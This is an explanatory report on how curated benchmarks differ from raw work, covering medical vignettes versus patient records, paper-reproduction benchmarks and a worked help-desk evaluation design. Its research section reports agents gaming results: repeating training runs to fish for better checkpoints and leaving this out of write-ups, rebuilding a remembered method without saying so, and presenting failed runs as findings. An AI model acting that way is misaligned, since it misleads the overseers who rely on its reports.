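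Exams are popular partly because they are easy to get. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, calls them "the lowest hanging fruit" in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*. Patient records come with privacy rules, and Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4 because their data terms barred sending it to outside companies. Tests on records therefore often use older or weaker models than tests on public vignettes, so a low score on records may reflect the model's age rather than the state of the records.

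Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) built MedHELM to bring more real data into testing. It is a set of 35 benchmarks covering 121 tasks that clinicians helped to define. Twelve of the 13 benchmarks they created from scratch use patient records, and 14 of the 35 are private. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 scored highest on communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1) and lowest on administrative work (0.53 to 0.63).

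In MedHELM, models did best at extracting specific information from clinical notes, but assigning billing codes to notes was among their worst tasks. Messy text is evidently no great obstacle when the question specifies what to look for. MedHELM doesn't test the same cases in raw and curated form, though, so it can't measure how much curation raises a score.

### When the model has to ask for the tests

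Hager and colleagues ran a paired comparison of three models on real patients. They selected 2,400 people who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). In one version, the models received the patient's history, physical examination, relevant laboratory results and scan reports all at once. In the other, they received only the history and had to request everything else before giving a diagnosis. All three models did worse in the second version.

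| Model | Everything supplied | Model requests information | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 |
| Open Assistant | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 |

In tests on patient records, WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although every guideline for these conditions recommends one. Open Assistant requested pancreatic enzymes for only 57% of the patients with pancreatitis, and diagnosed 44% of them correctly.

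Extra information could also make these models less accurate. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed pancreatitis much more reliably from the history and laboratory results alone than when it also had the examination and scans. Requesting only a few well-chosen tests could therefore have raised its score above what it achieved with all the information, but the models chose tests poorly.

All three models are versions of Llama 2, which is now very old. When given a laboratory result with its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low results as low. A model so unreliable at comparing two numbers is a poor guide to how current models would handle a chart. Four doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients with all the information supplied, and were 16 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the models. The doctors did not try the version in which they had to request information, so we can't tell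 how much accuracy a person would lose by having to ask.

The records were far from raw when they were given to the models. The team kept only patients whose first-listed diagnosis was one of the four conditions, and dropped anyone who had more than one of them or lacked an examination, laboratory tests or an abdominal scan. It also kept only the first result of each laboratory test, which removed any later results that conflicted with it. Since every patient had one of the four diseases, diagnosing disease in everyone did not lower a model's score. Patient groups this narrow cause spectrum bias.

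The team made the task harder than a doctor's in one way, by deleting the radiologists' conclusions, which a hospital doctor would have read and which would often have given away the diagnosis. The remaining findings were still informative. In 83% of the appendicitis cases, the scan reports described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The strongest evidence that good results carry over to patient records comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026). They tested o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024, on the records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The model and two experienced hospital doctors read the same text from each patient's record at three stages, and each time listed up to five possible diagnoses. A list counted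 as correct if it included the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, while one doctor was right about 42 and the other about 38. The difference was statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

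The design addresses several problems with vignettes. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the team drew patients at random from a two-week period and copied the text directly from their records. The records are private, so o1 is very unlikely to have seen them in training. Two other doctors read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a person or an AI had written a list, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

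The team also tested a preview version of o1 on published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. On 70 of them, it listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, 7 to 22 points above o1's results in the emergency department. That difference can't be attributed to curation, because the published cases were rare puzzles rather than ordinary emergencies, their text usually contained more information than a triage note, and the model could list more than five diagnoses. The model's advantage over doctors appeared both in the emergency department and in most of the team's tests on written-up cases.

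The study had only 76 patients, all ill enough for the hospital to admit them, so it left out the people who were sent home, including those who needed no treatment. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* points out that random samples also tend to miss rare but dangerous conditions. If a condition affects one patient in 100, a random sample of 76 would miss it almost half the time.

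In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, researchers praised the methods but had reservations about the conclusions. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the paper doesn't examine which patients the model got wrong, so the model's errors might be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms. Brodeur and colleagues themselves call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent a case is and where the patient should go next.

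Brodeur and his co-authors have become more cautious. The 2024 version of their paper had "superhuman" in its title, but they dropped it from the title in *Science*. In the published paper, they warn that benchmarks built from cases that clinicians have cleaned up, including several of their own, may overstate how well models do with "messy" data. Brodeur and three of the co-authors also led a January 2026 report on the state of clinical AI. According to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), many claims of "superhuman" performance rely on narrow tests that lack the uncertainty and incomplete information of everyday care.

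### Same hospital, opposite results

Hager found the models far behind doctors, while Brodeur found o1 ahead. Both studies used patients from the same hospital, so differences in how hospitals keep records are unlikely to explain the conflicting results, but the studies differed in almost everything else.

| | Hager and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Versions of Llama 2 | o1 and GPT-4o |
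| Patients | 2,400 with one of four abdominal diseases | 76 random admissions |
| Who chose the tests | The model, in one of the two versions | The doctors treating the patient |
| Clinicians' own conclusions | Removed | Left in |
| A correct answer | The right diagnosis | A list of up to five that includes it |
| Doctors' accuracy | About 88–93%, with everything supplied | 50–79%, depending on the stage |

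Better models probably account for much of the difference. From GPT-4 to o1-preview, the share of correct lists on the 70 published cases rose from 72.9% to 88.6%, and the median score on five cases about managing a patient's treatment rose from 42% to 89%. Hager's models came from a generation weaker than GPT-4.

The tasks also tested different skills. o1 never had to decide what to ask or which test to order, because the hospital's staff had already done so. Hager's models lost 11 to 13 points at that step, and the emergency study can't show whether a newer model would avoid the loss. More encouragingly, when the preview of o1 was asked which test to order next on 136 published cases, its plan matched what the doctors had done in 87.5% of them. But those reports build up to a decisive test, whereas a newly arrived patient could need any of dozens.

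The emergency records also contained clinicians' opinions. By admission, they included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan, so part of the task was to decide whether to agree with a colleague's conclusion. Even the triage data had a field for a "presumptive diagnosis". Hager and colleagues had removed comparable hints from their records.

Those opinions don't explain why o1 beat the two doctors, who read the same text. Its lead was largest at triage, when the staff had done the least. Between triage and admission, o1 gained 14.5 points while the doctors gained 23.6 and 19.7, so the extra notes evidently helped the doctors more. Even at triage, though, a nurse had already questioned the patient, so the model didn't have to.

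The two results are compatible because a model may interpret a record better than a doctor and still be worse at deciding what should go into it. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes MedAgentBench, in which agents have to retrieve patient data, order tests and prescribe drugs in a records system. This comes closer to testing the second skill, although a clinician had presumably already decided what each task should be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, did best of the 12 models tested, completing 69.67% of the tasks.

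### The same cases, rewritten

A paired comparison would match each published case with the patient chart it was based on. Reese and colleagues ran a rougher version of this in 2023. They took 75 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and used software to reduce each narrative to a list of standard medical terms. In a typical line, the patient had an enlarged spleen and gallstones but no shortness of breath three months before admission. GPT-4 then suggested diagnoses from the narrative or the list.

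| What GPT-4 received | Correct diagnosis listed, July 2023 | Correct diagnosis listed, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original narrative | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| List of findings | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| List with medical history and treatments added by hand | – | 13.3% |

The July test produced 29 correct cases from the narratives and 8 from the lists, but the lists lacked much of the information in the narratives because the software had picked up only certain kinds of findings. Adding more information by hand raised the August score by only two cases, which suggests that the missing facts were not the whole problem. Reese and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of lost information from that of a less readable style.

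OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4 between the two dates, and the score on identical narratives fell by 17 points. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had scored 64% on the same cases. The experiment is some evidence that a well-told case is easier to diagnose, but the results are too unstable to give a useful estimate of how much easier.

A list of medical terms also differs from a chart. It is shorter and tidier than the narrative, with no repetition or contradictions. Reese and colleagues considered the list the more realistic input because a hospital could produce it automatically and send it to an outside company without identifying the patient. A current model running inside a hospital's own systems can read the notes directly, which contain more information than the lists but also more clutter.

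### Reading the notes for diagnoses

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether models can work through that clutter. They gave 46 models 380 real notes from two hospitals and asked, for each of 29 conditions, whether the patient had it. The answer was sometimes explicit, but sometimes the model had to infer it from a drug or laboratory result. The table compares three of the best models with answering "yes" every time. The last three columns are averages calculated from the published rates. On average, a note contained 4.4 of the conditions.

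| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Found per note | Missed per note | Wrongly added per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.7% | 78.8% | 72.2% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 78.5% | 70.7% | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 15.1% | 26.3% | 4.4 | 0 | 24.6 |

None of the 46 models had an F1 above 72.5%. That is far below the roughly 99% that leading models score on medical exam questions, although the two tasks have little in common. The study appeared in November 2026, but most of its models date from 2024 or earlier. Three of the notes were too long for GPT-4 to process, but current models could handle their length.

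Debatable labels in the answer key may also lower the scores. A medical student labelled the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology trainee labelled those from the other, both under a senior radiologist's supervision. Two such readers would probably disagree about some notes, particularly those where they have to infer a condition, as professional reviewers do about legal documents. Without a second set of labels for the same notes, we cannot tell how close the best models came to the level of agreement between human readers.

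Using what the hospital did as the answer key causes a similar problem. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, a 2024 study, tested whether models could read an emergency doctor's notes and decide, for example, whether to admit the patient or prescribe antibiotics. Doctors who read the same notes agreed with the recorded decisions only 78% to 83% of the time. Some of those decisions depended on scans that came back after the doctor had written the note, and others may not have been the best care. A model that scored 80% on such a test might be doing as well as the notes allow.

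### Naming the disease or listing the possibilities

A model can score well on the final diagnosis but do poorly at an earlier step, even when the case is carefully written. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, to 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each case came in stages, with questions about the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

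The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions a doctor should consider before test results are in. They often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

That seems to contradict the emergency study, in which o1 was particularly good at listing possible diagnoses at triage. Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Brodeur's graders gave credit if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of five. Rao's graders counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Under that rule, a model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would fail about 80% of questions with ten options. With partial credit,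 the 21 models averaged between 81% and 90% across all types of question, and scored about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis.

The team also tested the models with optional reasoning turned off, which probably lowered their scores, and did not have doctors answer the same questions. The gap between the two types of question is still too large to dismiss, and it appeared in nearly every model, including the newest.

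Brodeur and colleagues report a result that suggests the same thing. In 18 teaching cases, they measured what share of the dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses appeared in each list of possible diagnoses at triage. The preview of o1 included a median of 92%, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors, though with so few cases the study could have missed a real advantage. A list can include the patient's actual disease and still omit one that a doctor needed to rule out, and a benchmark that checks only for the final diagnosis gives such a list full marks.

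## What do benchmarks built from research papers leave out?

Like a published case report, a research paper leads the reader to a conclusion its authors had reached before writing it. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Peter Medawar complained about this in a 1963 BBC talk, "Is the scientific paper a fraud?" He meant that the usual order of a paper (introduction, methods, results, discussion) misrepresents how scientists think, not that they make up their results. The order makes it look as if they collected facts with an open mind and only then asked what the facts meant. Medawar argued that scientists begin with a guess, which determines what they observe. He suggested putting the discussion first.

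Besides the original guess, a finished paper usually leaves out which questions the researchers dropped, how many versions of an experiment failed, which data they threw away, and why they thought the result was worth publishing. Anyone who repeats the work from the paper benefits from these decisions without making them.

### Twenty papers to reproduce

In PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, an agent gets a machine-learning paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its main results. The agent also gets some clarifications but may not use the authors' own code. ICML 2024, a leading conference, had selected all 20 papers for special presentation.

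The team worked with each paper's authors to break the work into smaller and smaller requirements, which produced a rubric of 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers. Some concern the code, some whether an experiment runs, and some whether the results match those in the paper. An AI model judges each criterion, and the score is a weighted average.

There is some evidence that models can grade this way. In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software tasks, three AI graders each agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. It is less certain that this holds for criteria about research results.

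In the first PaperBench tests, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. Those models are now very old, and newer ones may well have been trained on the papers. The scores still show that reproducing a paper was hard for models of that generation, even though the authors had already made the main research decisions.

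One of those decisions is easy to overlook. All 20 papers describe something that worked, at least for the authors, so an agent knows that a failed experiment is probably its own fault. A researcher with a new idea doesn't know that. Suppose that one new idea in five is any good, that a first attempt at a good idea fails 60% of the time because of bugs or poor settings, and that bad ideas always fail. After one failure, the chance that the idea is good is

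0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.13.

For a published method with a 95% chance of being sound, the same calculation gives 0.92. The agent working from the paper should therefore look for the bug, while the researcher with the new idea may do better to try something else. A benchmark made only of successful papers rewards persistence and doesn't test whether an agent knows when to give up.

### The same problem without the paper

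Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closest to a paired comparison, though it covers only one paper. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

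GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and its share fell to 15% when the team compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains from repeating runs. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, and it still fell short of the published result after the team gave it the paper's text. Implementing the idea was evidently difficult too, so the difficulty of coming up with it can't explain the whole shortfall.

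Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, even though it showed signs of remembering the paper and so had good reason to persist. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al.) reported similar impatience in older models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, whose agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results.

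Astra's lead can't be attributed to the paper alone, because Astra is also a newer model. Only Fable 5 was tested on the problem both with and without the paper, and results from one model on one paper are far too little to estimate how much a finished paper helps in general.

Even the version without the paper left some of the most important decisions to people.

| Decision | Reproducing a paper in PaperBench | Inventing a technique in InnovationEval |
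|---|---|---|
| What to study | Made by the paper's authors | Made by Epoch AI |
| How to measure success | Made by the paper's authors | Made by Epoch AI |
| Which method to try | Made by the paper's authors | Left to the agent |
| Which experiments to run | Mostly made by the paper's authors | Left to the agent |
| When to abandon an idea | Rarely arises, since the method is known to work | Left to the agent |
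| Which results to report | Made by the paper's authors | Left to the agent |

The agents handled the last decision badly. When they stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. This can make a useless technique look good, because scores vary by chance from run to run. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the technique does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

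Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. They could discover it because they had records of everything the agents did. Someone who saw only the write-ups would have had little reason to suspect it, and a benchmark builder who starts from a human paper usually has only the write-up.

### Cleaned results and data files

Bad runs can also mislead an agent that isn't trying to improve its score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment at Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and repeated the runs, and the finished paper would probably have shown only the good ones. A benchmark that gave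 an agent the data from such a finished paper could not test whether the agent would notice the mistake.

Some science benchmarks supply data files, but they differ in how much of the analysis they specify. ScienceAgentBench, from 2024, turned parts of 44 published papers into 102 programming tasks, each with data and a description of what the program should produce. In the original tests, the best agent without o1-preview solved 32.4% of the tasks in three attempts, and one using o1-preview solved 42.2%. BixBench, from 2025, leaves more of the steps to the agent. It supplies the files from more than 50 biological analyses and asks nearly 300 questions about them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only about 17% correctly when they had to use their own words.

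The lower score on BixBench fits the idea that choosing the analysis is hard, but isn't good evidence for that idea. The two benchmarks cover different sciences and grade different things, and the models tested are long out of date. BixBench's questions also come from completed analyses, so someone had already found something in the data worth asking about.

ScienceAgentBench tested its best ordinary agent with and without extra background knowledge from experts. The added knowledge raised the agent's score from 32.4% to 34.3%, or two more tasks, which suggests that a little expert guidance didn't add much to instructions that were already specific. The comparison didn't test how the agent would do with uncleaned data and no instructions.

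### Research that nobody has written up

Some organisations have tested agents on their own current work, where no paper exists yet. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports, research design and data centre analysis. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

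Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that October 2026 test, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because every piece of work would still have needed revision and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Both models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

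The results were similar for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent reproducing a paper doesn't have to pick out the key findings, because the abstract already states them.

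These results come from a handful of tasks at one organisation, which set the standard to suit its own needs. The selection also makes the models look worse, because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 became good enough to do it. Nobody gave the models a second version of the tasks with the experiments already designed or the findings already picked out, so we can't tell from the results how much those steps lowered the scores.

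OpenAI's figures cover a much wider range of everyday research, but they depend even more on which tasks people choose. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for checking on training runs and only 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model. The 46% average is therefore of little use to a team that mainly does one or the other.

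Researchers had also chosen which tasks to give an agent, and this selection, like the selection of benchmark items, could make the success rate higher or lower than it would be across all the research. In September 2026, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue, according to Fortune (2026). By the time a paper is published, researchers have already made these decisions.

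Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Fortune reports that humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's success charts from September exclude uncertain outcomes. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Uncertain outcomes are common in research, and researchers have to work out what they mean.

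### Do agents know how good their results are?

Before reporting a result, a researcher has to judge whether it will hold beyond the cases tested so far. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this on 26 long engineering and scientific-computing tasks, such as designing an aircraft or locating the sources of a series of earthquakes. Experts wrote the tasks instead of taking them from papers. An agent gets a starting solution and usually some test cases, but its final score depends on hidden cases. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated best attainable result.

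Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of the 14 models, at 54.6. When Cole and colleagues asked each model to forecast its hidden scores from the records of its runs, all 14 overestimated them, by 21 points on average. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but only 55% of scores fell within those ranges, and nearly all the others fell below them.

On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, the agents' work scored 18 points higher on the cases they could see than on the hidden ones. The agents had predicted a difference of 5.5 points. The difference depended on how the two sets were related.

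| Cases the agent could see | Average drop on hidden cases | Share of the drop that agents expected |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden ones | 10.6 points | About a fifth |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 points | About half |
| Different from the hidden ones by design | 23.8 points | About a quarter |

Two tasks had much larger drops. One required agents to detect faulty bearings in machines unlike those in their data, and the other to fill in areas hidden by clouds in satellite images of new regions. The agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. A paper that reported success only on the machines or regions in its data could be accurate and still give a poor idea of how well the method would work elsewhere, and reproducing its results would not test this.

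About half of the runs included a warning that the solution might not work on new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as far off as the rest. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour and told some of them to keep a change only if it did better on the visible cases. Those agents left their work unchanged more often, but their hidden scores did not improve. Their checks used the same limited cases that had misled them earlier.

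Reading more of the literature didn't help either. Five models scored almost exactly the same with access to a saved copy of the web as without it. The experts had chosen tasks that published methods could not solve without a lot of further work. Remembering SDPO apparently did help GPT-6 Astra, but the SDPO paper contained the answer that InnovationEval required.

The agents might be less overconfident on easier tasks. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent got two thirds of the way to the best attainable result, and an agent has more room to overestimate itself when its true score is low. All the forecasts also came from models, so we can't tell whether human engineers would have been better calibrated.

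The agents greatly overestimated how good their best work was, but they were more reliable when they only had to compare their own attempts, and could usually recognise the best one. Picking the attempt with the highest score on the visible cases, out of eight, raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect pick. Within a single run, agents submitted versions that scored on average less than two points below the best they had produced.

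## How do you build an evaluation that starts from raw inputs?

The most direct way to find out how well an agent handles unsorted work is to test it on unsorted work. The test's builders have to decide where the agent enters the work, which cases to draw, what record to supply, what clutter to leave in, what counts as success, how to compare the agent with people, and what to publish about the cases they dropped. Suppose a university's IT help desk tests an agent on 400 support tickets to find out whether it could handle the inbox. The help desk and its figures are invented, but real evaluations involve the same choices.

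### Where the agent enters the work

When a message reaches this help desk, a coordinator gives it a category and a priority. A technician then reads it and often writes back with a question. If the agent will replace the coordinator, the test has to start from the message as it arrived. If the agent will only draft replies for the technicians, the input should include the coordinator's labels, because the agent will have them on the job. Leaving them out would make the test harder than the job. More often, benchmarks make the test easier than the job, as when a legal benchmark supplies the facts that a judge has already established.

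Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that a benchmark should cover a whole process, including the preparatory and administrative steps, and that each kind of task should be about as common in it as in real work. They checked 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, with help from an AI model, and found none that met all their criteria. The criteria also include cost, fairness and relevance to government, so a realistic benchmark could still fail.

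### What arrived before anyone sorted it

The 400 tickets should be a random draw from everything that reached the inbox over a fixed period, such as one term. A list of closed tickets would leave out messages that technicians ignored, forwarded or never solved, although each closed ticket has a technician's answer attached. Whether to include spam is a judgement call, but spam that the university's mail filter removes before anyone looks can be left out, because the agent won't see it either.

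In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) also tested an assistant on 400 tickets, from a research computing centre at Purdue University. They started with 15,268 tickets and dropped 1,153 that an AI model judged unresolved and 783 from which it could not extract a question and an answer. Where a technician had done something for the user, such as raising a storage quota, the model rewrote the answer as advice on how to request it. The team then removed 632 answers that still claimed an action or described a temporary situation, along with near-duplicate questions. The model also wrote the questions from the whole conversation, so they may include details that a user gave only when a technician asked.

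These choices suit an assistant that can give advice but can't change anything, which is what Barezi and colleagues wanted to train. They had to remove near-duplicates because a repeated ticket could have put a test answer into the training data. A help desk that wants to know how an agent would handle its inbox should keep the repeats, since the agent would have to deal with them, for example when 30 messages arrive about one broken printer.

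### The record as it stood at 9:14

Each ticket needs the records that surrounded it when it arrived. For a message sent at 9:14 on 3 March, the agent should be able to search the help pages, the list of known faults and the user's earlier tickets as they were at 9:14. The help desk has to hide the technician's reply and every later trace of the outcome, such as the closing category, a rewritten subject line, or a help page added because of this ticket. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to freeze the whole test environment and keep the answers out of the agent's reach. In one benchmark they discuss, the correct results stayed in the computer's memory, where an agent could read them.

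An evaluation can also hide too much from the agent. If the technician saw a screenshot of the error, the agent should get it too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that chat logs with missing screenshots or replies biased its measurements.

The record should also keep the distractors that curators tend to remove, such as an outdated help page that contradicts the current one, or another user's ticket with the same error message but a different cause.

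### What does the sender need?

The technician's reply is a poor answer key for many of the 400 tickets. Some tickets never got a reply, and a good reply from the agent may reach the same result in a different way. The help desk should write down what the sender, or whoever handles the ticket next, needs. Two technicians can do this using the ticket's later history, before they see any of the agent's answers.

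| Kind of ticket | Number | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Clear question that a technician answered | 160 | The user can solve the problem with the reply |
| Too vague to answer | 70 | The agent asks for the missing detail |
| Needs a change that only staff can make | 60 | The right person gets the ticket with the details they need |
| Repeat of a fault already reported | 50 | The agent links it to the open ticket and tells the user |
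| Needs no reply, such as thanks or an automatic notice | 40 | The agent sends nothing and records a valid reason |
| Nobody ever solved it | 20 | The agent passes it on without inventing a solution |

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a similar scheme. Its AI judge can record success, partial success, failure, a correct transfer to a human, or a correct explanation that the request had no solution. The judge also flags any agent that claims to have done something it didn't do.

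The recorded reason matters for the 40 tickets that need no reply, because without it an agent that never answered anything would get full marks on them, as an empty response did on the impossible airline tasks in τ-bench. Graders should also compare each reply with the record. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tests agents on public-service work, agents with discretion read the files but did not act, while agents with instructions acted without reading. Some of their documents contradicted the records, which left more work for the staff.

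### People with the same inputs

If the agent handles 60% of the tickets successfully, the help desk still needs to know what percentage a technician would handle successfully. The technicians in the comparison must not have seen the tickets before, and they should get the same frozen record, search tools and time limit as the agent. If they can phone the user and the agent can't, much of the difference in success rates may come from the phone call.

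At least two people should work on the same tickets, because their disagreements show how far any score can be trusted. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 clinical research staff to find and grade side effects of cancer drugs in patients' notes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the staff's agreement on the severity of current side effects was between 0.22 and 0.51, depending on the set of notes.

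With an AI system's suggestions on screen, agreement rose to between 0.82 and 0.85, but the severity grades did not become significantly more accurate. People who all see the same suggestion tend to agree with each other whether or not it is right, so the technicians should work without seeing the agent's output.

### What to publish about the filtering

Even a careful team will drop some tickets, perhaps because an attachment is missing or the text is too sensitive to use. The team should publish how many it dropped at each step and why, and report scores for each kind of ticket. Readers can then work out what scores a more selective benchmark would have produced.

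Suppose the agent succeeds on 120 of the 160 clear questions and 120 of the other 240 tickets. Its success rate on the whole inbox is 60%. A benchmark builder who kept only clear questions with a recorded answer would have reported 75%, even if the builder left their wording unchanged.

### The same tickets in two forms

Curation also changes how the remaining tickets read, and a paired comparison can measure that effect. Somebody who knows the outcome writes a second version of each of the 400 tickets, with a clear statement of the problem, the relevant documents attached and the clutter removed. The agent then handles both versions in separate sessions, with the same tools, limits and grading. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison for coding requests, but in the other direction, starting from tidy requests. If the writer adds facts that the agent couldn't have found in the raw record,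 the comparison measures the effect of those facts as well as the tidying.

| | Solved in raw form | Not solved in raw form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in curated form | 205 | 60 | 265 |
| Not solved in curated form | 35 | 100 | 135 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Only the tickets with different results in the two forms affect the difference. Let b be the number solved only in curated form, c the number solved only in raw form, and n the number of tickets. Then

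difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error.

Here the difference is (60 − 35) / 400, or 6.25 points. The standard error is √(95 − 1.56) / 400, or about 2.4 points, so the interval runs from about 1.5 to 11 points. The agent does better with the curated tickets, but the true advantage could be anywhere from trivial to large.

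Pairing makes the estimate more precise. If the help desk had tested the agent on 400 curated tickets and a different 400 raw ones, with the same scores of 66.25% and 60%, the interval would have run from −0.4 to 12.9 points, so the result would have been compatible with no difference. The help desk would need four times as many tickets, or 1,600, to halve the width of the paired interval.

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) used the same kind of comparison at Meta to test whether a model writes better code when it reasons for longer. On 551 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate was 6.2 points higher at high effort than at low effort, with an interval of 2.2 to 10.2.

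An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical input, so the 35 tickets it solved only in raw form don't prove that clutter sometimes helps. On two related benchmarks, Shahidi and colleagues found that up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs. At that rate, running the 400 raw tickets twice would produce about 67 mismatches, compared with the 95 in the example. The help desk should run the raw tickets twice to learn how many mismatches to expect from chance.

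The formula also treats the tickets as independent. Thirty messages about one printer are not, since an agent that misunderstands the fault will probably fail on all 30. The help desk can allow for this by computing the interval from groups of related tickets, which will usually make it wider.

### When the important cases are rare

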